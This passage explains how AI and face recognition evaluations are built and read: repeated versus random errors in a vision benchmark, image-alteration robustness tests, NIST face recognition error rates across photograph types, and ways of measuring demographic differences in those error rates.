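| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The first five rows are the five best models. They average 96.9% on one try and 85.8% under the full rule.

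### Random errors and repeated ones

How far a score falls when questions are repeated depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. If its errors are random, the probability that it answers a question correctly five times in a row is $0.97^5$, or 86%. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it gets the other 97% right every time. The five tries are an illustration, not the exam's protocol, and the 86% is close to the five models' real average only by coincidence.

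In the exam, the best models mostly fail the same questions each time. They averaged 96.9% on one try and 95.5% when all four tries at the same question had to be correct, whereas random errors would have lowered the average to about 88%. The average fell further, to 85.8%, when all four questions in a family had to be correct. That is not far from the result if 3.1% of the questions always failed and were scattered at random, since about 88% of families would then contain none of them.

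GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its scores imply that it nearly always fails about 11 of the 544 questions, spread over about ten families. Repeating a question would rarely change whether the model answers correctly, but asking a slightly different one often would. Weaker models are less predictable. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall under the full rule comes from questions that a model failed all six times, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

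### How the questions were chosen

Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions and kept only those that any of five models got wrong even once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. They selected variants of these questions in a similar way, using two additional models. Four people then answered each original question, and if fewer than three got it right, Kelly's team dropped the whole family (the question and its variants). The team then checked the remaining families for ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers, and removed almost half of them.

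Selecting questions that some model has failed lowers scores by an amount that again depends on the kind of error. Suppose a single model is right 99% of the time on a large pool of easy questions. If it always fails the same 1%, those questions are the ones selected, and it will score zero on them. If its errors are random, about 4% of the pool is selected by chance, and the model will still score 99% on those questions on a second attempt. Selection lowers the score of a model outside the panel only to the extent that it shares the panel's weaknesses.

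A model that scores 97% on the exam therefore probably gets fewer than 3% of easy everyday questions wrong. The selection also affects comparisons over time. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scored 84.5% on one try, and part of GPT-6.2 Astra's 13-point lead over it may come from the selection. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, so comparisons among them are fairer.

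The human score also depends on which questions were kept. People answered 80.3% of the original questions correctly before the weakest families were removed, and 90.8% of those that remained, so the best models beat the average person on a single try. Nobody tested people on the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly. If people's errors were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would have a 21% chance of giving 16 correct answers in a row. Their errors may not be random, but the exam doesn't establish that people would pass the test that models fail.

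The lack of human answers also makes it harder to tell whether a question is flawed. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three questions caused very few errors. The models could share a weakness, or the variant could be flawed. Reviewers had checked the family and found nothing wrong, and when Claude Fable 5.2 went through the failures, it marked only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right. Answers to that variant from a few people would still be better evidence.

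### Errors of seeing

Claude Fable 5.2 also sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 was itself one of the models under test and read only one wrong answer from each model on each question it failed, but Gemini 4 Carbon, given the same task, attributed 72% to visual perception.

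This percentage mainly reflects the weaker models, which gave most of the wrong answers. The five best models gave only about 9% of them. Under the full rule, GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher on vision (90.2%) than on reasoning and language (88.9%), although the second figure is based on only 18 families. A Gemini image generator produced most of the images, so the results may not carry over to photographs.

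Longer reasoning before answering helped much less on vision tasks than on symbolic ones. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score under the full rule rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Evaluators must therefore also report the effort setting.

### Fixed questions about altered pictures

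*VLM-RobustBench* alters the picture and keeps the question and options fixed, the reverse of a rewording test. It applies 42 kinds of alteration at three severities each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 conditions. The main comparison covers nine models with freely available weights, on samples of MMBench and the harder MMMU-Pro. These models ran without random word choice, so changed answers can't be due to sampling.

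Removing the picture altogether gives a useful baseline. Accuracy then fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the text alone gives much of what the models use. The benchmark divides the loss under an alteration by this larger loss:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{altered}}}{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{no image}}}$$

An RCE of 100% means that the altered picture helps the model no more than having no picture. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 7.1 points lower on MMMU-Pro without the pictures and 7.4 points lower with strongly resampled ones, which gives an RCE of 104%. Because both drops are small, different answers to a few questions could change the RCE considerably.

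The table gives harmful flips (right answers that become wrong) and corrections (the reverse) for some of the on-or-off alterations, averaged over the nine models, as percentages of all questions:

| Alteration | MMBench, harmful | MMBench, corrected | MMMU-Pro, harmful | MMMU-Pro, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored top to bottom | 12.4 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| Mirrored left to right | 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
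| Colours inverted | 12.1 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Greyscale | 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Some of the harmful flips may not be errors. Mirroring a picture changes the right answer to a question about which animal is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about the colour of a car. The benchmark keeps the original answer in both cases, so it marks a model wrong for describing the altered picture correctly.

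Across all conditions on MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B's answers changed from wrong to right slightly more often (about 2.8%) than from right to wrong (2.4%). Its accuracy on clean images was only 31.5%, so this result is more likely due to luck than robustness.

The severity of an alteration was a poor predictor of its effect. Mild glass blur lowered MMBench scores by an average of 8.1 points, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. Strong resampling had the largest effect, lowering scores by 26 to 34 points depending on the model. A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, extends the test to 15 models, including GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same pattern.

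## Government tests of face recognition on good and poor photographs

Developers can tune a face recognition system to any photographs they can get, including those in a public test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore runs its tests on photographs that developers never see.

Developers send NIST compiled software that fits a fixed programming interface, and NIST runs it. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes the submissions as prototypes, mostly from commercial suppliers' research laboratories, so they may differ from products on sale. Taking part is free and voluntary. By March 2026 developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the verification test, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

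### Four error rates

A verification (1:1) test needs two lists of photograph pairs: pairs that show one person and pairs that show two different people. If $s$ is the similarity score of a pair and $T$ is the threshold, the false non-match rate (FNMR) and the false match rate (FMR) are

$$\mathrm{FNMR}(T) = \frac{\text{same-person pairs with } s < T}{\text{all same-person pairs}} \qquad \mathrm{FMR}(T) = \frac{\text{different-person pairs with } s \ge T}{\text{all different-person pairs}}$$

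According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), when a test pairs photographs of two different people, they should be of the same sex and similar in age and ethnicity. Random pairs would make the task look too easy, because someone who borrows a passport will probably choose one belonging to a person who looks like them.

An identification (1:N) test needs a gallery of N enrolled faces and two lists of searches, one for people who are enrolled and one for people who are not. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the right person with a score at or above the threshold. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not enrolled that return anyone with a score at or above the threshold. Each such search counts once, however many wrong people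 it returns.

Identification is harder because every search gives the system N chances to make a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the two false positive rates would be related by

$$\mathrm{FPIR} = 1 - (1-\mathrm{FMR})^N$$

With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of 1.6 million, this gives an FPIR of 80%. Reducing it to 0.3% would require an FMR of about one in 530 million. If the FMR was measured on carefully matched pairs, the FPIR in a real gallery is somewhat lower than this, because most of the people in the gallery differ in sex or age from the person in the probe.

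Investigators often search without a threshold. The system then returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review. Every search for someone who isn't enrolled therefore returns only wrong candidates, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%. For these searches, NIST counts a miss when the right person is not ranked first.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases missed matches. In an invented example, an evaluator compares a million different-person pairs and a thousand same-person pairs.

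| Threshold | Different people accepted | FMR | Same person rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.01% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.0001% | 20 | 2% |

All three rows describe the same system, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false positive rate. NIST fixes the false positive rate and compares systems by their miss rates. Its verification test uses a default false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, roughly what Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID.

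The threshold can't be compared between systems, because each developer chooses its own scale. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by one of the NIST scientists behind the tests, gives four algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. The fourth column gives the share of different-person pairs that score at least as high.

| Algorithm | Year | Score | FMR at that score | Outcome |
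|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 2024 | 6,803.72 | below 0.00005% | strong match |
| Paravision | 2025 | 0.4118 | below 0.00005% | strong match |
| NEC | 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | failed match |
| Cogent Thales | 2014 | 2,521 | 48% | failed match |

A similarity score of 0.41 from one algorithm is strong evidence of a match, but 0.56 from another is not enough. NIST warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match, even when they run from 0 to 100.

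### The dispute over Amazon Rekognition

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of the US Congress with mugshots of other people, and reported 28 false matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) recounts the argument that followed. The ACLU had kept the default threshold of 80%. Amazon replied that this setting was meant for tasks such as finding celebrities on social media, and that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. The ACLU answered that it was dangerous to sell a system that was inaccurate at its default setting and came with so little guidance.

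The ACLU had in effect estimated an FPIR at one threshold, about 5% if it searched for all 535 members. A threshold of 99% would have returned the same number of false matches or fewer, but the test couldn't measure how many correct matches the higher threshold would have lost, because none of the people searched for were in the gallery. Deciding which threshold is better for police work would require both error rates at both thresholds.

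Amazon's objection is sound for customers who follow its advice, but the ACLU's result applies to those who leave the default threshold unchanged. Seeing the label "80%", they may also think that four out of five matches are right. Amazon also suggested that the mix of people in the gallery could explain why a disproportionate number of the false matches were people of colour.

### Mugshots, borders and kiosks

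NIST repeats its identification test on several kinds of photograph. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page from a company that takes part, describes them:

- mugshot: taken from the front in a controlled setting, often 480 by 600 pixels
- profile: a side view from the same session as a mugshot, with the same image sizes and compression
- webcam: taken with a cheap camera on a movable mount, 240 by 240 pixels, often poorly lit and heavily compressed
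- visa: taken with good equipment in a controlled setting, 300 by 300 pixels
- border: taken at a crossing with a cheap camera, often against bright light, mostly 320 by 240 pixels
- kiosk: taken by a fixed camera above a touchscreen while the traveller looks at the screen, 320 by 240 pixels

People at a kiosk usually have their heads tilted down, sometimes by more than 45 degrees, and the camera may cut off the top of a tall person's face. The table gives miss rates, in per cent, from March 2023 for galleries of 1.6 million images. "Threshold" means NIST set the threshold to limit the FPIR to 0.3%, and "first rank" means there was no threshold and the right person had to come first. The best results in different rows may come from different algorithms.

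| Photographs compared | Best, threshold | Best, first rank | Neurotechnology, threshold | Neurotechnology, first rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot and mugshot | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Visa and border | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Mugshot and webcam | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.82 | 0.77 |
| Border and border, at least 10 years apart | 1.23 | 0.45 | 6.82 | 1.22 |
| Visa and kiosk | 4.77 | 3.87 | 24.12 | 5.10 |
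| Mugshot and profile | 5.89 | 5.17 | 16.00 | 5.81 |

The angle of the head seems to matter more than the quality of the camera. Profile photographs have the same sizes and compression as mugshots, yet the best algorithm misses almost 60 times as many of them. Webcam photographs are small, badly lit and heavily compressed, but the best algorithm still finds more than 99% of the people in them. Border and kiosk photographs have similar resolution and lighting problems, so tilted and cropped faces probably explain most of the difference between 0.16% and 4.77%. The table doesn't show the effect of compression separately, because no two of its image types differ only in compression.

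Poor photographs lower the right person's similarity score more often than they put the wrong person first. Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 24.12% of kiosk searches with a threshold but only 5.10% without one, so in at least 19% of searches it ranked the right person first but with a score too low to accept. An officer reviewing a list of candidates might have found those people, but an automatic gate would have turned them away.

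An algorithm can also do well on mugshots but poorly on kiosk photographs. Neurotechnology reports that its algorithm was in the top 4% of 341 submissions on frontal and profile mugshots, but when a threshold was applied, it missed five times as many people in kiosk photographs as the best algorithm did. When the mugshot gallery grew from 1.6 to 12 million images, Neurotechnology's miss rate rose from 0.26% to 0.65%, while the best rate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

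Grother says that face recognition should be expected to work within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable conditions. The envelope for head angle is narrow, allowing 5 degrees of turning or nodding and 8 degrees of sideways tilt, but good algorithms often succeed well outside it. Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself in a database with 12 million other people and searched it with ten recent algorithms. They ranked the portrait first with a high score even when the search photograph showed his head turned by 90 degrees. Because these are selected photographs of one man, they show what is possible, but the profile results give a better idea of how often recognition fails.

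### One miss in 500, or one in 30

The Federation of American Scientists reports that on 30 March 2026 the best system missed about one match in 500 on mugshots, and that the miss rate was about 18 times as high, one in 30, for kiosk photographs searched against a gallery of visa photographs.

These two figures seem to come from different tasks. One in 500 is a verification result, at a false match rate of one in a million, but searching a gallery is identification. For identification among 1.6 million mugshots, the same report gives a miss rate of about one in 2,000 at a false positive identification rate of 0.3%, from results up to 2025. Kiosk photographs cause nearly 70 times as many misses as that. In NIST's results from March 2023, the best miss rates for mugshots and kiosk photographs differed by a factor of 48.

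The one-in-30 figure may instead come from NIST's verification test, which also has a category for comparing kiosk photographs with border photographs. If so, the factor of 18 is a fair comparison and only the description is wrong. Either way, one in 30 is a believable miss rate for a leading system, since the best miss rate for identification on kiosk photographs was already about one in 21 in 2023. The one-in-500 figure could mislead because it doesn't describe searches.

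Identification is the harder task but has the lower miss rate on mugshots. The two tests probably use different pairs of photographs, and some people have several images in the identification gallery, which gives a search more than one chance to find them.

The leading algorithms have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its latest algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches and in searches with visa and border photographs, where it made over 40% fewer errors than the company's 2025 submission. The announcement contains no error rates and no separate result for kiosk photographs, so it doesn't show whether the gap between good and poor photographs has narrowed.

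Face recognition has improved so quickly that the age of the software can matter as much as the quality of the photograph. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best miss rate in mugshot searches fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025. Grother therefore lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and advises agencies to require regular updates in their contracts.

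### Mistakes in the test photographs

When a system misses one search in 2,000, a small number of bad test images can account for much of its error rate. NIST (2021) removed unsuitable images from its mugshot tests, mostly side views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs hanging on the wall behind the person. Every algorithm's miss rate fell as a result.

In searches of 12 million mugshots, Grother found unusually high scores between some photographs labeled as different people, and attributes them partly to twins and siblings and partly to people enrolled under two identities. In the second case, the apparent false positive is a correct match with a wrong label. As with ImageNet, wrong labels may account for a larger share of the remaining errors as the systems improve.

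### Why Labeled Faces in the Wild no longer separates systems

Academic researchers long compared face recognition systems on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of faces from Yahoo news stories. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of them showing the same person. Leading systems passed 99% accuracy years ago. A system with 99.8% accuracy makes 12 errors and one with 99.7% makes 18. The sampling error on each score is about 0.1 percentage points either way, so the difference between the two could be due to chance.

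The number of pairs is an even greater problem for measuring false matches. As with random changes to an image, getting all 3,000 different-person pairs right shows only that the FMR is probably below about 0.1%. NIST compares systems at an FMR of one in a million, a thousand times lower, and showing a rate that low would take about three million pairs without an error. In its study of group differences, NIST estimates false match rates from over a billion pairs, which would give about a thousand false matches at a rate of one in a million.

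The photographs are also easier than the collection's name suggests. The researchers who built it used faces detected in the news pictures, which tends to leave out faces that are very dark, small or turned away. The systems may also have been trained on photographs of many of the same people. The Federation of American Scientists notes that academic systems generally train on photographs of public figures, such as a collection of ten million images of about 100,000 people, and people in the news are likely to be among them.

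NIST has also tested this kind of photograph. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) included 2.5 million pictures by photojournalists and amateurs. A year later, NIST (2020) listed only mugshots, profile views and webcam photographs in its identification test. NIST later added visa, border and kiosk photographs, which all come from official procedures, so its tests are more useful for judging face recognition at borders than on pictures from the web.

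### Finding defects in a photograph

The simplest remedy for a poor photograph is often to take another while the person is still there. A program that checks image quality can prompt the operator to do this by showing either a single quality score or the specific fault.

Yang, Grother and colleagues (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, evaluate programs that look for specific defects in photographs, such as closed eyes, blur, compression damage, poor exposure or a turned head. For measures such as head angle, they compare the program's estimate with a known value and report the average error, with a penalty when the program finds no face. They conclude that all the programs have "some success". In May 2025 they added photographs blurred by real air turbulence to a resolution test that had relied on artificial blur.

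Known values can also be wrong. In March 2024, Yang and colleagues added 10 degrees to all the recorded angles for one set of tilted heads after finding a systematic offset in how the original values had been determined. Before the correction, a program that estimated those angles perfectly would have appeared to be off by 10 degrees.

Detecting a defect in a photograph does not necessarily predict a failed match. For example, an uneven background counts as a defect because official portraits should have a plain one, but it may make no difference to a system that crops the picture to the face.

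### Does a quality score predict a missed match?

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*, with results up to March 2025, tests whether a photograph's quality score predicts recognition failure. Fifteen accurate verification algorithms compare border photographs with visa-like ones, at a threshold that gives a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 1%. NIST then discards the 1% of border photographs with the lowest quality scores and recalculates the FNMR. If the score predicted failure perfectly, the new FNMR would be zero.

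Suppose 100 of 10,000 people fail to match, and 40 of them are among the 100 with the lowest quality scores. Discarding those 100 photographs leaves 60 failures among 9,900, so the FNMR falls from 1% to 0.61%. The other 60 people with discarded photographs would have to pose again even though the system had recognised them. (These figures are invented.)

No program in NIST's test is guaranteed to give low scores to the photographs that fail. NIST found that the programs are better at picking out the very worst photographs than at finding a larger group of doubtful ones. Discarding photographs brought a larger relative improvement when NIST set the initial false non-match rate (FNMR) at 0.5% than when it set it at 5%.

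For kiosk photographs, which include many more very poor ones, NIST discards the lowest-scoring 20%, again starting from an FNMR of 1%. Even a scoring method that caught every failure would then reject at least 19 photographs that match for every one that doesn't. Photographs with low scores can therefore be much more likely to fail than others, even though most of them would match. That may be acceptable to an operator who can take another picture in two seconds, but a low score would be a poor reason to refuse someone a service.

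Part of the difficulty is that a match depends on two photographs, while the program scores only one. Grother attributes the remaining errors mainly to very poor image quality, ageing over many years, childhood and injury. Only the first is a fault in the photograph. A sharp, well-lit photograph of a 25-year-old should get a high quality score, but it may not match one of the same person at 13.

NIST's quality test also counts only missed matches, although poor photographs can cause false matches too. Grother shows a 32-by-24-pixel face image that gets a high similarity score with a different person, and reports that the rates of false and missed matches both rise as the head turns. Keeping such photographs out of the system can lower both rates, which changing the threshold can't do. A quality check may therefore be useful for reducing false matches even if it predicts few of the missed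 ones.

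## Error rates for different groups of people

A single false match rate (FMR) averages over everyone in a test, so it can be low even if the system often confuses people of one age, sex or origin with each other. For the verification (1:1) results in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall FMR of 0.00003, about one in 33,000. The Federation of American Scientists found that the leading algorithm of March 2025 wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Before rounding, the second rate is 358 times the first.

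Both rates are higher than the overall rate, probably because the group results cover only pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, while the overall rate also covers less similar pairs.

Researchers use the term "demographic differential" for a difference in an error rate between groups. NIST prefers this term to "bias", which has different meanings in different fields.

### The 2019 study

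*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019; NIST IR 8280) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots and pictures from visa applications, immigration applications and border crossings. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

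On the immigration application photographs, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matters. On mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had higher rates than men, though this difference was smaller than the differences by origin. Children and old people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

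The groups with the most missed matches differed between mugshots and border photographs. On mugshots, algorithms missed matches more often for Asian and American Indian people than for white and African American people. On border photographs, they missed matches more often for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attribute this to image quality, because police take mugshots with equipment standardised to work well for all races, and border officers do not use such equipment.

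### Why false matches persist in good photographs

NIST describes two ways poor photography can make missed matches more common in one group. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at an angle. Better lighting and an adjustable camera would help.

A network can falsely match two people from the same group if developers trained it on few people from that group, because it may not have learned the features that distinguish them. A sharper photograph won't correct this.

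A small shift in the scores can have a large effect on the FMR, because the threshold is far into the tail of the distribution. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the average is 0 for one group and 0.1 for another. With a threshold of 0.4, the FMRs are about 0.00003 and 0.00135, a ratio of 43. The ratio would be 17 at a threshold of 0.3 and 110 at 0.5. A stricter threshold can therefore lower both rates and still increase their ratio.

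Critics have objected that NIST's photographs are too good to represent real use. NIST replies that large differences in false positives occur even with good portraits, and that poor quality may increase or reduce them, depending on the algorithm.

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight systems on computer-generated faces and found almost no group differences on passport photographs but large ones on simulated security camera images. On good photographs of real people, however, the highest false match rate among four racial groups was 6 to 19 times the lowest, so the result for generated passport photographs, which seems to contradict NIST, may not apply to real ones. Geradts also found that newer, more accurate systems did not have smaller group differences.

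### Eight groups in one gallery

NIST also measures group differences in identification (1:N). The gallery holds medium-quality border photographs of 349,746 adults. NIST searches it with 858,098 good application photographs, some of people in the gallery and some of people who are not. The groups combine two sexes with four regions of birth, and their sizes in the gallery are very unequal:

| Region of birth | Women | Men |
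|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 27,994 | 17,188 |
| West Africa | 10,675 | 12,163 |
| South Asia | 63,412 | 64,094 |
| East Asia | 94,115 | 61,147 |

NIST uses the same threshold for every search, because a working system usually can't adjust the threshold to the person in the photograph. NIST sets it so that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 0.2% for Eastern European women.

In one of NIST's examples, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women, which would mean that about 40% of searches for East Asian women who aren't enrolled wrongly return a match. In another, the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times as high as for Eastern European women. For some other algorithms, no group's rate is more than three times that of Eastern European women.

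These ratios depend partly on the gallery, because a group with more people in it offers more chances for a false match. NIST therefore divides each group's FPIR by the number of people $n_g$ from that group in the gallery:

$$\text{implied FMR}_g = \frac{\mathrm{FPIR}_g}{n_g}$$

The two gaps are about the same size after adjusting for how many women from each group are in the gallery. The ratio for East Asian women falls from 200 to about 60 because the gallery has 3.4 times as many of them as Eastern European women. The ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50 because the gallery has far fewer of them.

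The formula assumes that nearly all false positives involve two people from the same group and that the algorithm compares the probe with each gallery image separately. Some algorithms instead adjust their scores to the whole gallery or use a faster search that skips most comparisons. In 2019, Grother and colleagues found that some very accurate identification algorithms had no detectable group differences in false positives.

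### Reducing many groups to one number

NIST's verification results cover 50 groups, from five regions, five age ranges and two sexes. Let $e_1, \dots, e_D$ be the error rates of $D$ groups. Worst over best and worst over geometric mean are

$$\frac{\max_i e_i}{\min_i e_i} \qquad\qquad \frac{\max_i e_i}{(e_1 e_2 \cdots e_D)^{1/D}}$$

Both equal 1 if all the groups have the same rate. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income, averages the differences between all pairs of groups and compares the result with the mean rate $\bar e$. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, give the formula as

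$$G = \frac{D}{D-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |e_i - e_j|}{2D^2\,\bar e}$$

It ranges from 0, when all rates are equal, to 1, when one group has all the errors.

Suppose four groups have FMRs of 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. The worst rate divided by the best is 100. The geometric mean is the fourth root of $10^{-13}$, or about 0.00056, so the worst rate divided by the geometric mean is about 18. The table shows how the measures change with these rates.

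| Rates | Worst over best | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 18 | 0.91 |
| All ten times lower | 100 | 18 | 0.91 |
| Only the first rate ten times lower | 1,000 | 32 | 0.93 |
| First and last groups combined, with equal weight | 51 | 6 | 0.80 |

None of the measures changes when every group's error rate falls tenfold. All of them get worse when one group's rate improves, although nobody is worse off. The worst-over-best ratio changes the most, because it depends on only two groups. If any group has no errors, both ratios require dividing by zero.

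Combining groups can hide much of the difference between their error rates. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022), which introduced a Gini-based measure for biometrics, therefore recommends reporting how the evaluator defined the groups and how large they are. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes other measures that combine false matches and missed matches in one score, but that score also depends on the weight given to each kind of error.

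In July 2022, NIST published a draft report on these measures, IR 8429. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reports that NIST found none of them ideal but favoured the worst error rate divided by the geometric mean. Nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this measure for missed matches, but between about 6 and more than 300 for false matches. Corsight AI announced that its algorithm had equal false match rates for Black and white test groups, yet its worst false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean. These results are compatible because NIST's measure also covers other regions and age groups.

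ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) includes worst over geometric mean and the Gini coefficient, and NIST describes both as mandatory under that standard. However, research by the testing company Fime and academic partners found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias, according to Sanon's *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (2026).

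### Ratios and absolute rates

If one group's FMR is 1% and another's is 3%, the gap can be described as a ratio of 3 or a difference of 2 percentage points. ISO/IEC accepts both descriptions, but they can give different impressions of progress. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a system whose error rates fall from 2% for men and 4% for women to 1% and 2%. The difference falls from 2 percentage points to 1, but women's error rate is still twice men's.

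The number of people affected depends on the absolute error rates. If two groups had error rates of one and two in a billion, the twofold difference would hardly matter. But suppose a stadium checks 10,000 visitors from each of two groups against a list of banned people, and almost none of them are on it. A false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.2% for one group would produce about 20 false alarms, while an FPIR of 4% for the other would produce about 400.

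Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested facial recognition searches in the Police National Database, and the results became public in December 2025. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rates for Asian and Black people are about 100 and 138 times the rate for white people. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* adds that these gaps appeared at a lower accuracy setting. The Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm with "no statistically significant bias". That description alone doesn't show that the groups have equal error rates, because a small test can miss a large gap.

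For the ten best verification algorithms in NIST's results of March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists calculated these average ratios of FMRs:

| Groups compared | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| West African to Eastern European | 23 |
| Women to men | 4.6 |
| Over 65 to aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

It also examined successive algorithms from eight companies. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC had reduced all three ratios over time, while SenseTime's had increased. Developers can apparently reduce the differences between groups, but improving accuracy doesn't do so by itself. In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) still described the differences as persistent.

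### Objections to the ratios

Error rates for small groups are noisy, and the ratio of two such rates is noisier. Comparing the worst and best of 50 groups also tends to select rates that are extreme by chance. But NIST's billion pairs of different people average about 20 million per group. At an FMR of one in 15,000, that would give about 1,300 false matches, so chance probably doesn't explain most of a factor of 358. This count understates the uncertainty, because the groups differ in size and the same people appear in many pairs. The average ratio of 23 between two whole regions is more reliable.

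Region of birth is also an imperfect stand-in for ethnicity, which NIST doesn't have on record for these photographs. NIST chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, leaving out France, Britain and the United States. The regional groups still mix ethnicities, since Nigeria alone has many ethnic groups and NIST combines it with other West African countries. Cameras and lighting may also differ between countries, which could explain part of a regional gap in error rates.

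Label errors affect identification more than verification. Suppose 1% of the people searched for in one group are also enrolled under a second name, as some people in NIST's mugshot collection are. Counting correct matches to those second records as false positives would add about one percentage point to an FPIR that might otherwise be 0.2%. In verification, a randomly chosen pair would rarely contain both of a person's records. If such errors are more common in some countries than in others, they could make FPIR differ between groups. Labels for sex can also be wrong. In NIST's gallery, about 0.2% of people have photographs with different recorded sexes, because of a typing error or a change in what the person reported.

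The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the company finds error rates differ by a factor of about 1.5 between racial groups. This could be right for a particular product with a looser threshold and broader groups than NIST's, but without published data nobody can check which errors the figure covers. The figure is hard to reconcile with an average ratio of 23 among leading algorithms, unless the company measures something different or its own algorithm's error rates differ unusually little between groups.

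### Self-declared labels in Brazilian video

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) uses public videos of 5,103 elected Brazilian politicians who declared their own race or colour when registering as candidates, so it does not rely on guessing race from photographs or birthplace. The categories come from the Brazilian census and include *parda*, which has no direct English equivalent and describes 45.3% of Brazil's population. However, electoral quotas and public funding may influence which category a politician chooses.

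One network compared 547,519 faces from the videos with a gallery of 70,861 official portraits. Diano and colleagues sorted the faces into easy, medium and hard sets by their similarity to the same person's portrait. The network ranked the right person first for 99.97% of the easy faces, 98.97% of the medium ones and 19.10% of the hard ones. Accuracy barely differed between groups on the easy and medium faces. On the hard faces, the network recognised white politicians most often, followed by black and *parda* politicians, and those in the "yellow" and indigenous categories least often.

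Accuracy on hard faces is low partly because a face counts as hard only if a network has already given it a low similarity to the right portrait. Sorting faces this way can also hide a difference between groups. If the network gives one group lower scores, more of that group's faces end up in the hard set, but the groups may have similar accuracy within each set. The share of each group's faces in the hard set would therefore be as informative as the accuracy there.

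The results for indigenous politicians also depend on the test. When some of the people searched for were missing from the gallery, this group had the highest first-rank accuracy instead of one of the lowest. The group's small size may explain this, since indigenous people make up only 0.6% of Brazil's population.

### A separate threshold for each group

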